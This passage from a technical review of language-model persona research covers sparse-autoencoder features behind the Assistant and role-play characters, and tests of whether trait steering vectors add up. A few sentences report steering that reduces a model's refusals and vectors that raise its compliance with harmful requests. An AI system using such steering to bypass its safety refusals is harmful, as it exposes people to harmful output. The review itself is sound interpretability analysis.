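The penalty on feature strengths also affects which features the network learns. In the nurse example, describing the warm and patient part of her as 0.8 of warmth plus 1.0 of patience gives a penalty of 1.8. A single feature pointing straight at (1.4, 0.8, 0) would need a strength of only 1.61. If nurses are common in the training text, the penalty favors learning one "nurse" feature over using the two traits. A nurse feature in the dictionary doesn't show that the model lacks a separate representation of warmth, nor does the absence of one show that the model builds nurses out of traits.

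Researchers can also describe a trait as a set of features. In *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, Courtis and Hu (2026) averaged the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model separately on texts high and low in each Big Five trait, then passed both averages through an existing sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. They ranked the features by how much they differed between the two averages and searched for the number that steered the model best. Steering worked best for extraversion with nine features that raise it and four that lower it. For openness, the best number that raise it was 25, but that was the most the initial search tried, so the true best may be higher.

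Openness doesn't necessarily have more parts than extraversion. Steering openness worked worst, so the search may have added the wrong features. LLM judges picked out the text steered towards conscientiousness in 94% of trials and the text steered towards openness in 50%. For human raters, the figures were 98% and 30%. Courtis and Hu also didn't measure whether the features for one trait changed the other traits, so the features may not be specific to the traits they are supposed to make up.

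### The Assistant, a teacher, a robot and a dog

*Many Are My Names*, by Adelaide Danilov and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to take whole characters apart in this way. The model was Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, and the dictionary had about 65,000 features at each of layers 9, 17 and 22. In three separate settings, the model answered as the Assistant, played one of four characters (Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; and Poppy, a dog), or wrote short stories about other characters. The first two settings used messages from emotional users, because the researchers expected strong feelings to bring out the differences between speakers.

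This produced 42,500 samples. The researchers recorded which features were active on the tokens between the user's turn and the model's, and on the words "you" and "I". Thousands were, so they filtered them:

1. They dropped features that were active in fewer than 40% of samples at a given position, or 60% for the pronouns.
2. They dropped features that were about equally common for the Assistant, the four characters and the stories.
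3. They reworded the prompts, for example from "You are" to "Respond as", and dropped features that disappeared.
4. They steered the model with each remaining feature on 12 new prompts, and an LLM judge described the effect. A feature survived only if its effect was consistent.

Filtering left 108 of the 11,755 features active at layer 9, 225 of 31,357 at layer 17, and 196 of 26,364 at layer 22. The researchers then sorted the remaining features by their effects. Tone features change the manner of speaking, for example to childlike or gritty. Concept features bring in a subject, such as dogs or machinery. Narrative features make the writing more literary, and a small group makes any speaker more like the Assistant.

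These are some of the tone and concept features of each speaker at layer 17:

| Speaker | Concepts | Tones |
|---|---|---|
| The Assistant | mentorship, gratefulness, medical emergency | colloquial, self-deprecating, academic |
| Jamy | hard work, simplicity | American South, gritty, relaxed |
| Jane | teacher, thinking | friendly, exaggerating, emotional |
| Robot | robots, technology, physical body | analytical |
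| Poppy | dog, young child, hugs | childlike, melancholic, gentle |

Most of these fit the speakers, but a few probably reflect the data. An assistant has no special link to medical emergencies unless its users are distressed, and few people would call a cheerful dog melancholic.

Danilov and colleagues counted a feature as present in a speaker if the speaker's share of the feature's activity was at least half the largest share held by any speaker. The Assistant and all four characters had 24 features in common at layer 9 (22% of the surviving features), 20 at layer 17 (9%) and 9 at layer 22 (5%). The model seems to begin with a common speaker and add what is specific to each character in later layers. There are only 7 tone and concept features at layer 9, compared with 72 at layer 17 and 78 at layer 22.

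The tone and concept features also affect characters they aren't typical of. Depending on the layer, 94 to 100% of the tone features had a consistent effect on the Assistant when used for steering. The same was true of 100% of the concept features at layer 9, 92% at layer 17 and 71% at layer 22. When steered with a childlike feature, the Assistant introduced itself as a really big helper, like a super smart robot.

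These rates are somewhat inflated, because the filter had already removed features that worked in fewer than two of the six combinations of setting and steering direction. The steering was also strong, at twice each feature's peak activation. Random directions of similar strength passed the same filter 40 to 72% of the time, though their effects were mostly incoherent and none made a speaker more like the Assistant.

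### What role-play keeps from the Assistant

Many of the Assistant's features stayed active when the model played other characters. Features for the Assistant's typical habits, such as reassuring the user or asking if there are any questions, were active in 82% of Assistant samples on average and 57% of role-play samples. One feature, which makes the model comfort the user and validate their feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for every speaker, including the robot and the dog. An early feature for being an AI was active in 47 to 99% of samples, depending on the character. In stories, nearly all of these features were active in about 2% of samples or fewer.

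Steering gave similar results. Most features for the Assistant's habits changed the behavior of role-play characters but not of story characters. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-play character, unlike a story character, is the Assistant with additions. But role-play and stories share a group of features that the Assistant mostly lacks, which the researchers call Immersive Simulation Mode. Suppressing two of these features made Gemma sound like an assistant reading out a part, and steering with them moved the activations along a direction similar to the Assistant Axis.

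By this account, Poppy is the Assistant's core plus immersion, dogs and a childlike voice. Unlike a Big Five profile, this composition includes subjects, ways of speaking and a mode of performance as well as traits. The Assistant shares most tones and concepts with Jane, about twice as many as chance would predict, but surprisingly, its identity features are strongest in the robot.

The difference between role-play and stories may be partly due to the task. In role-play, the character talks with an emotional user and can comfort them. In the story samples, the user only asks for a story, so a feature for comforting the user is of little use. The role-play and story characters were also deliberately different, so that features specific to one character would not be counted as shared. A stronger test would put the same Jane in both settings and have someone in the story tell her about the problems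 that users brought to her in role-play.

The filter in step 2 also affects the comparison, because it removed features that were about equally common in the Assistant, the four characters and the stories. The study found that the Assistant and story characters had only 1, 7 and 4 features in common at the three layers, but those counts leave out the removed features. The near-absence of the comforting feature from stories was measured directly, so it is more reliable than the claim that the two populations barely overlap.

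### The check on Llama, and its limits

Danilov and colleagues repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B, using a dictionary that other researchers had trained, with twice as many features. The number of features common to all five speakers fell from 45 to 17 to 10 across three comparable layers. The Assistant and role-play shared 45, 27 and 34 features, while the Assistant and stories shared 0, 2 and 4. The features for the Assistant's habits and identity were active in 74% of Assistant samples, 56% of role-play samples and at most 0.1% of story samples.

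This makes it unlikely that the main pattern comes from one model or one dictionary. But both models were tested with the same user messages, characters, filter thresholds and judging procedure, so any bias in these would appear in both. The study also used only four characters, all of them friendly. A villain would be a better test of whether the Assistant's core survives, because comforting the user would conflict with the role. The replies were only 50 tokens long, so the study can't show whether the core fades during a long conversation.

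The labels depend partly on an LLM judge, Qwen 3.7 Max. Two people checked 191 steered outputs, and the judge's verdicts matched the first person's in 92% of cases, about as often as the two people agreed with each other. But the two people were checking whether an output showed the effect the judge had already described, so they would probably not have caught an inaccurate label, such as "gritty" for a feature better described as "tired". The researchers read the steered outputs for the main groups of features themselves, which helps, but they acknowledge that the boundaries between groups are a matter of interpretation.

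The counts are the least certain part. Sparse autoencoders often split one concept among several features, and the 40% threshold is based on a figure from other dictionaries of about 2.5 features per concept. A different dictionary or threshold would change the counts of 24, 20 and 9, although the downward trend would probably remain. For the same reason, the counts can't be compared with the dimension counts from studies that map the whole character space.

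The study also doesn't measure how much of Poppy the surviving features leave out. Those features are about 1% of the ones that were active, and nobody has rebuilt her from them. To do that, a researcher could subtract the Assistant's average activations from Poppy's, fit the difference with her surviving features by least squares, steer the Assistant with the fitted sum, and check whether readers still recognise the dog.

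## Adding traits together by steering

Least squares can show that a character's vector is close to a weighted sum of trait vectors, but it can't show that steering with that sum produces the character. A more basic test is to steer with two trait vectors at once and check whether their effects add up.

Adding two trait vectors a and b, with coefficients α and β, gives an exact sum at the layer where researchers add them, but their effects may not add up after the later layers. For a small push, the change in the next-token scores is roughly J(αa + βb) = αJa + βJb, the sum of the two separate changes, where J is the Jacobian of those scores with respect to the layer's activations. This approximation gets worse as the push gets longer, and a push that visibly changes a character is not small. If the two scaled vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, the combined push is also 1.41 times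 as long as either one. The effects of the same two vectors could therefore add up at low coefficients but not at high ones.

### The four-condition test

The test needs four conditions: no steering, vector A alone, vector B alone, and both. The questions, layers and coefficients must stay the same throughout. Here is an invented example in which a judge scores every response for trait A:

| Steering | Score for trait A |
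|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| A | 70 |
| B | 30 |
| A and B | 65 |

Vector A adds 50 points and vector B adds 10, so the additive prediction is 20 + 50 + 10 = 80. The measured score is 65, so the interaction is −15. As a formula:

interaction = both − A − B + none

All four conditions are necessary. Comparing 65 only with the unsteered 20 would make the combination look like a success, and comparing it only with the 70 for A alone would show a loss of 5 points instead of 15.

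The same responses also need scores for trait B and any other trait that might change. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which audits how models treat people with different combinations of attributes, combines several scores into one profile and measures the length of the interaction. If the interaction is −15 on trait A and −8 on trait B, its length is √(225 + 64) = 17.

An interaction is also noisier than the four averages it is calculated from, because it combines their errors. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 and each condition has 100 responses, the standard error is 2.5 for each average and 5 for the interaction. An interaction of −15 would then be fairly clear, but one of −5 could easily be chance. Detecting an interaction of −5 as clearly as one of −15 would take about 900 responses per condition.

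### Floors and ceilings

Scores can't go below 0 or above 100, which can create an interaction even when the vectors don't interfere. If the unsteered model scores 60, A alone gives 90 and B alone gives 85, the additive prediction is 115. The combined score can't exceed 100, so the interaction must be −15 or lower.

A ceiling can also hide an interaction. If the unsteered model already scores 94 out of 100 and vector A raises this to 97, vector B could cancel half of A's effect and lower the score by only a point or two. Zai and colleagues had this problem with their Jungian functions. Their unsteered models scored between 64 and 90 out of 100 on every function, and no vector raised a score by more than 10.8 points.

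Measuring a character by the share of answers that match it also distorts results before the share reaches 0 or 1. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that this share follows an S-curve as steering gets stronger, while its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) for a share p, change linearly. If the effects of two vectors add in log-odds, their effects on the odds multiply.

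Two steering vectors whose effects add exactly on the log-odds scale can appear to interact when their effects are measured in percentage points. Suppose half of a model's answers match a character, and either vector alone raises this to 80%. Each vector multiplies the odds by 4, so together they give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. Adding the two 30-point gains predicts 110%, so the vectors appear to interfere with each other by 16 points. If the model instead starts at 5% and either vector alone raises this to 20%, together they give 54%. Adding the gains predicts 35%, so the vectors appear to strengthen each other by 19 points.

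Geneticists have the same difficulty when they ask whether a gene's effect depends on the environment. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* points out that, with enough data, any non-linear rescaling of additive measurements produces interactions. Some interactions remain under every rescaling that keeps the scores in order, such as when a gene raises a measurement in one environment and lowers it in another. Similarly, in the invented example above, vector B raises the score from 20 to 30 on its own but lowers it from 70 to 65 when A is present. If the 5-point drop isn't noise, no such rescaling can remove the interaction.

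Rescaling doesn't help when scores are stuck at the top or bottom of the scale. *Are Genetic and Environmental Risk Factors for Psychopathology Amplified in Children* makes this point about a symptom checklist on which many healthy children score zero. Similarly, if a judge gives 100 to nearly every response, the scores don't show how those responses differ.

The simplest precaution is to choose coefficients that keep all four scores, and the prediction, well inside the scale. Another is to compare coefficients instead of scores. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) found that the response to steering is not proportional, and argues that a sideways shift of the response curve can be measured even where a ceiling makes its height unreliable for comparison. For two traits, a researcher could find the coefficient at which vector A brings the score to 60, with and without vector B.

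### PERSONA

The best evidence that trait vectors can add up comes from *PERSONA*, by Xiachong Feng and colleagues. They followed Anthropic's procedure to build ten vectors for Qwen 2.5 7B, one for each end of each Big Five trait. They steered the model with each vector at four coefficients, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers to held-out questions for the trait:

| Vector | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
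| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| Consistent | 27.2 | 51.1 | 69.2 | 79.5 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

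The scores for dependable and calm start above 93, so the vectors can lower them but not raise them. The score for self-interested reaches only 20.8 at the highest coefficient, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the model's safety training.

Doubling a coefficient is the same as adding a vector to itself, so the table can be used to test whether effects add. If they did on this scale, each step would raise the score by the same amount. For nervous, the step from 0 to 1 adds 33 points and the step from 1 to 2 adds 51. For careless, the same steps add 81 and 12. An S-shaped curve would explain both patterns if the careless score passes through the steep part in the first step and the nervous score is still on the steep part in the second.

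The tests of vector arithmetic used the BFI-44, a questionnaire with 44 items on the Big Five. Because models describe themselves unreliably, GPT-4o turned each item into a situation. To assess carelessness, for example, one could ask the model how it would prepare for an important job interview the next morning. GPT-4.1-mini then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each answer showed the trait.

The questionnaire scores rose as the coefficient increased from −1 to 2, with a correlation above 0.9 for most traits. Dependable was the exception because its score was already near the maximum. Scores can correlate this highly with the coefficient without rising in equal steps, though. For example, the correlation in the table is 0.95 for nervous and 0.93 for careless.

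Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors gave high scores for both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. Subtracting the solitary vector from the outgoing one raised extraversion more than using the outgoing vector alone. We would expect this if the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, because subtracting one is then like adding more of the other. These results show that adding and subtracting vectors moves scores in the expected direction, but not that it moves them by the expected amount.

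### Inventive plus nervous

For one pair, the study reports all four conditions. Feng and colleagues steered with the inventive and nervous vectors at a coefficient of 1, and also scored carelessness, because the nervous and careless vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.60. The last two rows follow from the other four:

| Steering | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
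| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |
| Additive prediction | 88.2 | 45.4 | 11.2 |
| Interaction | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.0 |

All three predictions are within a point of the measured scores. Treated as one profile, the interaction has a length of 0.7, compared with 41 for the whole shift from the unsteered model. The side effect on carelessness also adds up. The inventive vector raises it by 0.7 points, the nervous vector by 7.7, and the two together by 8.4.

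The scores for the two target traits are also far enough from the limits of the scale that ceiling effects are probably small, although carelessness is close to the floor. The result is very clean, but this was an easy pair, because the researchers chose the inventive vector for being nearly perpendicular to both of the others. They describe their vectors as approximately perpendicular, yet calm and dependable have a cosine similarity of 0.75, outgoing and careless 0.64, and calm and careless −0.71. Outgoing plus careless would have been a harder test, since their vectors overlap and both traits start with plenty of room to rise.

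Another experiment held the outgoing vector's coefficient at 1 and varied the compassionate vector's from −1 to 2. Extraversion barely changed, staying between 84.2 and 86.1 at layer 20, with a similar pattern at the four neighbouring layers. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that the two vectors are independent.

Their compassion scores fit the additive prediction less well. Without the outgoing vector, subtracting one unit of compassion lowers the score from 90.8 to 71.8, as the table of single vectors shows. With the outgoing vector, it lowers the score only from 91.0 to 85.3. The additive prediction is 72.0, so the interaction is about +13. The two sets of scores come from separate experiments and might not be fully comparable, but they agree to within 0.3 points at coefficients of 0 and 1. Perhaps the outgoing vector also makes the model kinder, and this shows only when the score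 is well below the top of the scale. The paper doesn't discuss it.

### What PERSONA leaves open

One complete four-condition test at one coefficient is weak evidence for a general rule. Ten vectors make 45 pairs, or 40 if pairs of opposite ends of the same trait are excluded, and the study gives no additive prediction for any combination of three. Zeng and colleagues steered with pairs at a higher coefficient and sorted them by whether both traits remained, one dominated or both weakened.

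Language models also produced nearly all of the scores. Judge models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave similar scores, and three human experts rated 200 responses. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.91 with those of GPT-4.1-mini. But all 200 responses came from steering with one vector at a time, and the judges may be less reliable on answers that combine traits, such as one that is both nervous and inventive.

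The study's best-known result comes from steering one trait at a time. On PersonalityBench, a separate set of about 90 situational questions per trait, steering Llama 3 8B achieved an average score of 9.60, and fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, achieved 9.61. Each score is the sum of two ratings out of 5, one from steering towards the high end of a trait and one from steering towards the low end. The maximum is therefore 10, and both methods are so close to it that the benchmark is of little use for comparing them. Prompts containing a longer description of the trait reached 9.43. The self-interested end, which was hard to steer towards in Qwen, scored 4.75 out of 5 here, so the difficulty may depend on the model, the judge or the strength of the steering.

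The study's dialogue experiments use larger combinations. Before each reply, the model predicts a coefficient between −2 and 2 for each Big Five trait based on the situation, and the system adds the weighted trait vectors together. In one example, a public defender with an urgent deadline has to turn down a team lunch. The system adds one unit of the "dependable" vector and subtracts one unit of "outgoing" and half a unit of "compassionate", and the reply becomes noticeably firmer.

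GPT-4.1-mini preferred the steered replies to unsteered ones in 73 to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model. However, the judge's prompt labelled the replies as steered and non-steered, which could have influenced its choice. The study also didn't test one vector at a time, so we can't tell from the win rates whether the effects added up.

Some side effects don't appear in any trait score. The unsteered Qwen model complied with 25.3% of the harmful requests in a standard test set. Steering with the inventive vector raised this to 29.8%, and steering with the consistent vector lowered it to 20.5%. The study didn't test whether such changes also add up, which matters for anyone deploying a combined character.

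### Other successful combinations

*BILLY* (Pai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined whole characters, such as a creative professional and an environmentalist, by averaging their vectors and adding the average at layer 20 with a coefficient of 2. Averaging two vectors gives each half the strength it would have alone or in a simple sum.

They tested the method on creativity tasks, such as thinking of unusual uses for a mug. On that task, GPT-4o-mini rated the originality of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers at 4.71 out of 5 with steering and 4.03 without it, although the unsteered model had also been told to be creative. Eleven volunteers rated a small sample and also preferred the steered answers on all four tasks. Every mixture that included the creative professional scored highly. Three vectors worked better than one, but adding up to four more made no further difference.

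The creativity scores can't show whether both characters are still present in the mixture. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, three LLM judges divided 100 points among five qualities for each response. Two of the five are relevant here:

| Steering | Creative | Environmental |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 14.9 |
| Creative professional | 43.2 | 13.5 |
| Environmentalist | 19.2 | 30.8 |
| Average of both | 43.9 | 12.3 |

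The creative score in the mixture is as high as with the creative vector alone, even though that vector is applied at half strength. The environmental score is lower than with no steering. Adding the full effects would give 29.4, and adding half of each would give about 22. Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring, since a flamboyant style lowers the scores for the other qualities. The creative vector could also be longer than the environmental one and so dominate the average.

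Pai and colleagues say that the effect is not a simple sum, and that the environmentalist supplies the content while the creative professional supplies the style. When asked to redesign a hospital, the model suggested community gardens as the environmentalist and "Fractal Forests" growing under glass domes as the mixture. This reading is plausible, but the mixture's answer also contains the line "gravity-defying gravitational waves cradle fragile forms", which suggests that some of the originality is just strangeness. The mixture may be useful for brainstorming, but it isn't evidence that traits add together.

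In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) had more success at keeping every attribute they combined. They steered the language of the answer, its brevity, and the model's willingness to answer requests it would normally refuse, which are features of the output rather than character traits. They used two Llama and two Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They added each vector at the layer where it worked best alone, which was an early layer for language and a middle layer for the other two.

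They combined the measures for each attribute with a score for relevance, using the harmonic mean, which punishes a combination that gains on one measure and loses on another. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18. They compared the results with asking for the same things in the prompt:

- Language plus reduced refusal did better than the prompt in all four models.
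- Language plus brevity generally did worse than the prompt, and the results varied more between languages.
- All three together did better than the prompt in all four models, with the most variation between languages.

This shows that several vectors can work at once, but not that their effects add up, because the combined vectors were compared with a prompt rather than with the sum of their separate effects. The prompt was also a weak baseline when one of the goals was to reduce refusals, since the models often refused anyway.

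Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine well when they are nearly perpendicular. Almost all the cosine similarities between their vectors were close to zero. The exception was language and brevity, which overlapped slightly in the late layers and were also the less successful of the two pairs they tested. But two pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the overlap was in later layers than the ones where they added the vectors.

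The overlap may also come from how they measured brevity. They counted tokens, and the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so an answer could switch language, stay equally brief and still get a worse score. They found that the overlap was larger for languages that need more tokens, and acknowledge that it may partly reflect the length of the text. Scoring brevity against an unsteered answer in the same language would separate the two explanations.

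## When traits interfere, and what helps

The inventive and nervous vectors in *PERSONA* added up almost exactly, but they were nearly perpendicular. Most pairs of traits overlap more. Overlap changes how far a combined push moves the model along each trait, and a researcher can calculate the change before steering. This calculation explains some failed combinations, but others seem to fail because the combined push is too strong.

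### The arithmetic of overlap

Suppose warmth is (1, 0), patience is (0.6, 0.8) and bluntness is (−0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1. Warmth has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to patience and −0.6 to bluntness.

Adding warmth and patience at strength 1 gives (1.6, 0.8). The reading on a trait is how far this push goes along that trait's direction. It is 1.6 on warmth and 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.6 on patience, so both traits come out stronger than intended. Adding warmth and bluntness gives (0.4, 0.8), and the reading on each is only 0.4. When two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of c are added at strength 1, the reading on each is 1 + c.

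A researcher can correct for this by solving for the coefficients, as least squares does for the weights on a character's traits. For a reading of 1 on both traits, each coefficient has to be 1/(1 + c), where c is the similarity between the traits. That is 0.625 for warmth and patience, and 2.5 for warmth and bluntness. A warm, blunt character therefore needs a push of length 2.24, twice the 1.12 needed for a warm, patient one. Long pushes tend to make the text incoherent, so opposed traits are hard to combine even when the equations have an exact solution. At a similarity of −1 there is no solution, because the two traits are opposite ends of one axis.

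### A theorem about two traits

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, proved a result with the same structure. They assume that a push changes a trait's score in proportion to its reading on that trait:

g(h + δ) = g(h) + a(δ · μ) + error

Here g is the score, h is the list of activations, δ is the push, μ is the trait's direction with length 1, and a is a positive constant. The error can grow with the square of the push's length, and the assumption covers only pushes up to a certain length. Another assumption is that adapting a model to a trait mostly amplifies the part of the activations that already lies along the trait's direction. The rest of the change is at most a small fraction, β, of the activations' length. Finally, each vector on its own has to bring its trait close to the maximum score.

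If we add the vector for trait A at full strength and λ times the vector for trait B, and their similarity c is zero or positive, both traits come close to the maximum when λ is at least 1 − c plus a small margin that depends on β. This is because the reading on B is c + λ, which reaches 1 when λ is 1 − c, and the reading on A is 1 + λc, which is never below 1. Warmth and patience have a similarity of 0.6, so a warm, patient character needs only about 0.4 of the patience vector.

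If c is negative, at least one trait falls short at every value of λ, and improving the separate vectors doesn't remove the shortfall. For example, bluntness reaches a reading of 1 when λ is 1.6, but warmth is then 0.04.

The theorem fixes the coefficient on A at 1, so it doesn't rule out combining opposed traits. If both coefficients can change, 2.5 times each vector gives a reading of 1 on both traits. That push may be too large for the linear assumption to hold, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. The shortfall also depends on the angle between the vectors. With a similarity of −0.05, λ = 1.05 gives readings of 0.95 on A and 1 on B, a difference few people would notice.

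A companion theorem covers subtraction, which is easiest when the traits are perpendicular or opposed. Subtracting bluntness from warmth raises the warmth reading from 1 to 1.6. Subtracting patience instead lowers it from 1 to 0.4, because this also removes some warmth.

Ma and colleagues' experiments test whether Big Five scores stay stable when the researchers reword the prompts, but they don't test these theorems. A further theorem, on building a new character from the Big Five vectors, assumes that the five directions are perpendicular, but measurements often show that they aren't.

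### How much the Big Five overlap

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, computed a difference of means for each Big Five trait from thousands of texts with high or low labels. The cosine similarities between the five directions were:

| | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.37 | −0.48 |
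| Conscientiousness | | 0.04 | 0.33 | −0.41 |
| Extraversion | | | 0.25 | −0.46 |
| Agreeableness | | | | −0.55 |

Only conscientiousness and extraversion are close to perpendicular. Neuroticism points away from the other four traits, which mostly point the same way. A plain sum of openness and extraversion would score 1.68 on each trait, while a plain sum of agreeableness and neuroticism would score 0.45 on each.

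The paper also reports that three principal components explain 93 to 96% of the variance among the five directions in four models. This is less impressive than it looks, because five vectors span at most four dimensions once their average is subtracted. Three components would therefore explain 75% even if the variance were spread equally across all four.

How much trait directions overlap depends partly on the method used to find them. The regression directions in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* were approximately perpendicular. A regression can discount information that several traits share, whereas a difference of means keeps it. However, the regression directions barely changed the model's open-ended writing, so regression may not be an easy way to avoid overlap.

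### All pairs of 19 traits

The largest study of combinations is by Zeng and colleagues, who first sorted 53 traits by how a model responds to steering. For each trait they measured the average score without steering, and the average gain when they raised the coefficient from 0 to 2.5, both out of 100. They used three labels:

- Natural: the model scores at least 70 without steering and gains at most 10 points.
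- Steerable: the model scores below 70 without steering and gains at least 10 points, with a rising trend in at least one layer.
- Intractable: the model scores below 70 and gains at most 10 points, or the method can't produce a usable vector.

Of the 53 traits in Qwen3 8B, 28 were steerable, 24 were natural and one was intractable. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural. Steering worked best on exaggerated or unwelcome behaviour, with average gains of 42 points for hyperbole, 41 for impoliteness and 39 for hallucination. Moving the threshold of 70 by 5 points either way changed no labels, but moving the required gain by 5 points changed up to 10.

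A trait that starts above 70 and gains more than 10 points fits none of the labels. Optimism in gpt-oss-20b started at 76.0 and gained 10.3, and the study counted it as steerable.

Zeng and colleagues then took the 19 general traits, which include the Big Five, evil, sarcasm and humour, and steered Qwen3 8B with all 171 possible pairs. They added both vectors at layer 20 with a coefficient of 2.5, the highest they had tested. They compared each trait's score in the pair with its maximum score when steered alone:

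- Constructive: both traits score at least 50, and neither loses more than 20 points.
- Dominant: one trait scores at least 50, and the other loses more than 20 points.
- Destructive: both traits lose more than 20 points.

There were 64 constructive pairs, 67 dominant pairs and 40 destructive ones. Every destructive pair consisted of two steerable traits:

| Pair | Number | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Average combined score (out of 200) |
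|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 172 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 | 119 |
| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 | 71 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that a natural trait acts as an anchor. At worst its partner disappears, but the two never collapse together.

### Why some pairs collapse

This result follows partly from the definitions. A natural trait scores at least 70 without steering, so its score is high with or without its vector. Suppose a natural trait scores 85 without steering and 90 with it, and a steerable trait scores 20 and 80. If combining the vectors cancels both of their effects completely, the natural trait loses 5 points and the steerable one loses 60. The pair counts as dominant, although neither vector had any effect. A pair counts as destructive only if the natural trait falls well below the model's default level,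 which is a much stricter condition.

The 51 pairs without a collapse all include at least one of the same three natural traits, so they are also not independent evidence. The same test on gpt-oss-20b would be more informative, because seven of its general traits are natural.

The labels don't show whether the two traits' effects add up, because the study compares the pair only with each trait steered alone. Suppose the model scores 30 for humour without steering, 80 with the humour vector and 5 with the somber vector. If the effects add, the score with both vectors should be 80 + 5 − 30 = 55. A measured score of 55 would match that prediction, but the study would still label humour as suppressed because it is 25 points lower than with the humour vector alone. The four-condition test would separate this side effect of the somber vector from a true interaction.

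Some pairs fit two labels or none. If both traits fall from 95 to 70, the pair is both dominant and destructive. If one trait falls from 50 to 45 and the other from 70 to 60, the pair is not dominant, destructive or constructive. The published definitions don't resolve these cases, although all 171 pairs have a label.

Destructive pairs had the highest average cosine similarity (0.24), compared with 0.13 for constructive pairs and −0.02 for dominant ones. If opposed vectors were the main cause of the collapses, destructive pairs should have had the lowest. A conflict in meaning is also an unlikely cause. The paper's examples of destructive pairs include angry with evil, and evil with sarcastic, and an angry villain is an easy character to imagine.

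The strength of the steering is a more plausible explanation. When two vectors of equal length have a similarity of 0.24, their sum is 1.57 times as long as either vector, and the coefficient was already at the top of the range. Steering that strongly could make the text incoherent, and a judge would then give both traits low scores. This can't be the whole explanation, because the sum is nearly as long, at 1.50 times, at the constructive pairs' average similarity. But Zeng and colleagues report no coherence scores for the pairs, so we can't tell whether the low scores came from coherent replies that lacked both traits or from replies that made no sense. Repeating the pairs with a coefficient of 1 or 1.25 would help to show whether the steering was too strong.

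A random-vector control would also help. For angry plus evil, a researcher would steer with the angry vector plus a random vector of the same length as the evil one. If anger falls just as much, the drop isn't specific to the evil vector. Zeng and colleagues ran no such control. They also have only one result per pair, so they can't estimate its variance. Random variation is probably the smaller problem, though. The single-trait results they kept in detail had about 200 responses per setting and a typical standard deviation of 15 to 17 points, so those averages are accurate to within a few points.

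The study is good evidence that strong steering with two vectors often fails in Qwen3 8B, but weaker evidence for a general rule about which traits can be combined.

### Orthogonalising the vectors

The most obvious remedy for overlap is to orthogonalise the vectors, or make them perpendicular. The simplest version keeps one vector and subtracts from the other whatever points along it. This preserves the first trait but weakens the second. For warmth and bluntness, it changes bluntness from (−0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8). Adding warmth gives (1, 0.8), which scores 1 on warmth but only 0.04 on the original bluntness vector.

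A symmetric version changes both vectors by the same amount, making them perpendicular while keeping them as close as possible to the originals. These are the readings on the original traits at strength 1:

| Method | Warmth and patience | Warmth and bluntness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Subtract the overlap from the second vector | 1 and 1.24 | 1 and 0.04 |
| Symmetric version | 1.26 and 1.26 | 0.63 and 0.63 |
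| Keep the vectors and solve for the coefficients | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Every corrected vector in the table is a mixture of the two original vectors. For example, the (1, 0.8) above is 1.6 times the warmth vector plus the bluntness vector. So when a researcher adds both vectors at the same layer, orthogonalising is only an indirect way of choosing coefficients.

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tried five ways to reduce the overlap between Big Five vectors in Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. They steered with one vector at a time, towards the high end and then the low end, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5. With the original vectors in Llama, steering for openness changed the openness score by 3.1 points and the neuroticism score by −3.5. With the symmetric method, one of the five, the changes were 2.9 and −3.0. For every trait in both models,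 the largest side effect was still at least 80% as large as the intended effect.

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that perpendicular vectors don't guarantee independent behaviour. One reason may be that the symmetric version makes the new vectors perpendicular to each other but not to the original traits. The new warmth vector has a similarity of 0.95 to the old one but still −0.32 to the old bluntness vector, and the judge scores bluntness as people normally understand it. In Llama, the new vectors kept 83 to 94% of the original signal, so they probably also kept much of the overlap with the other traits.

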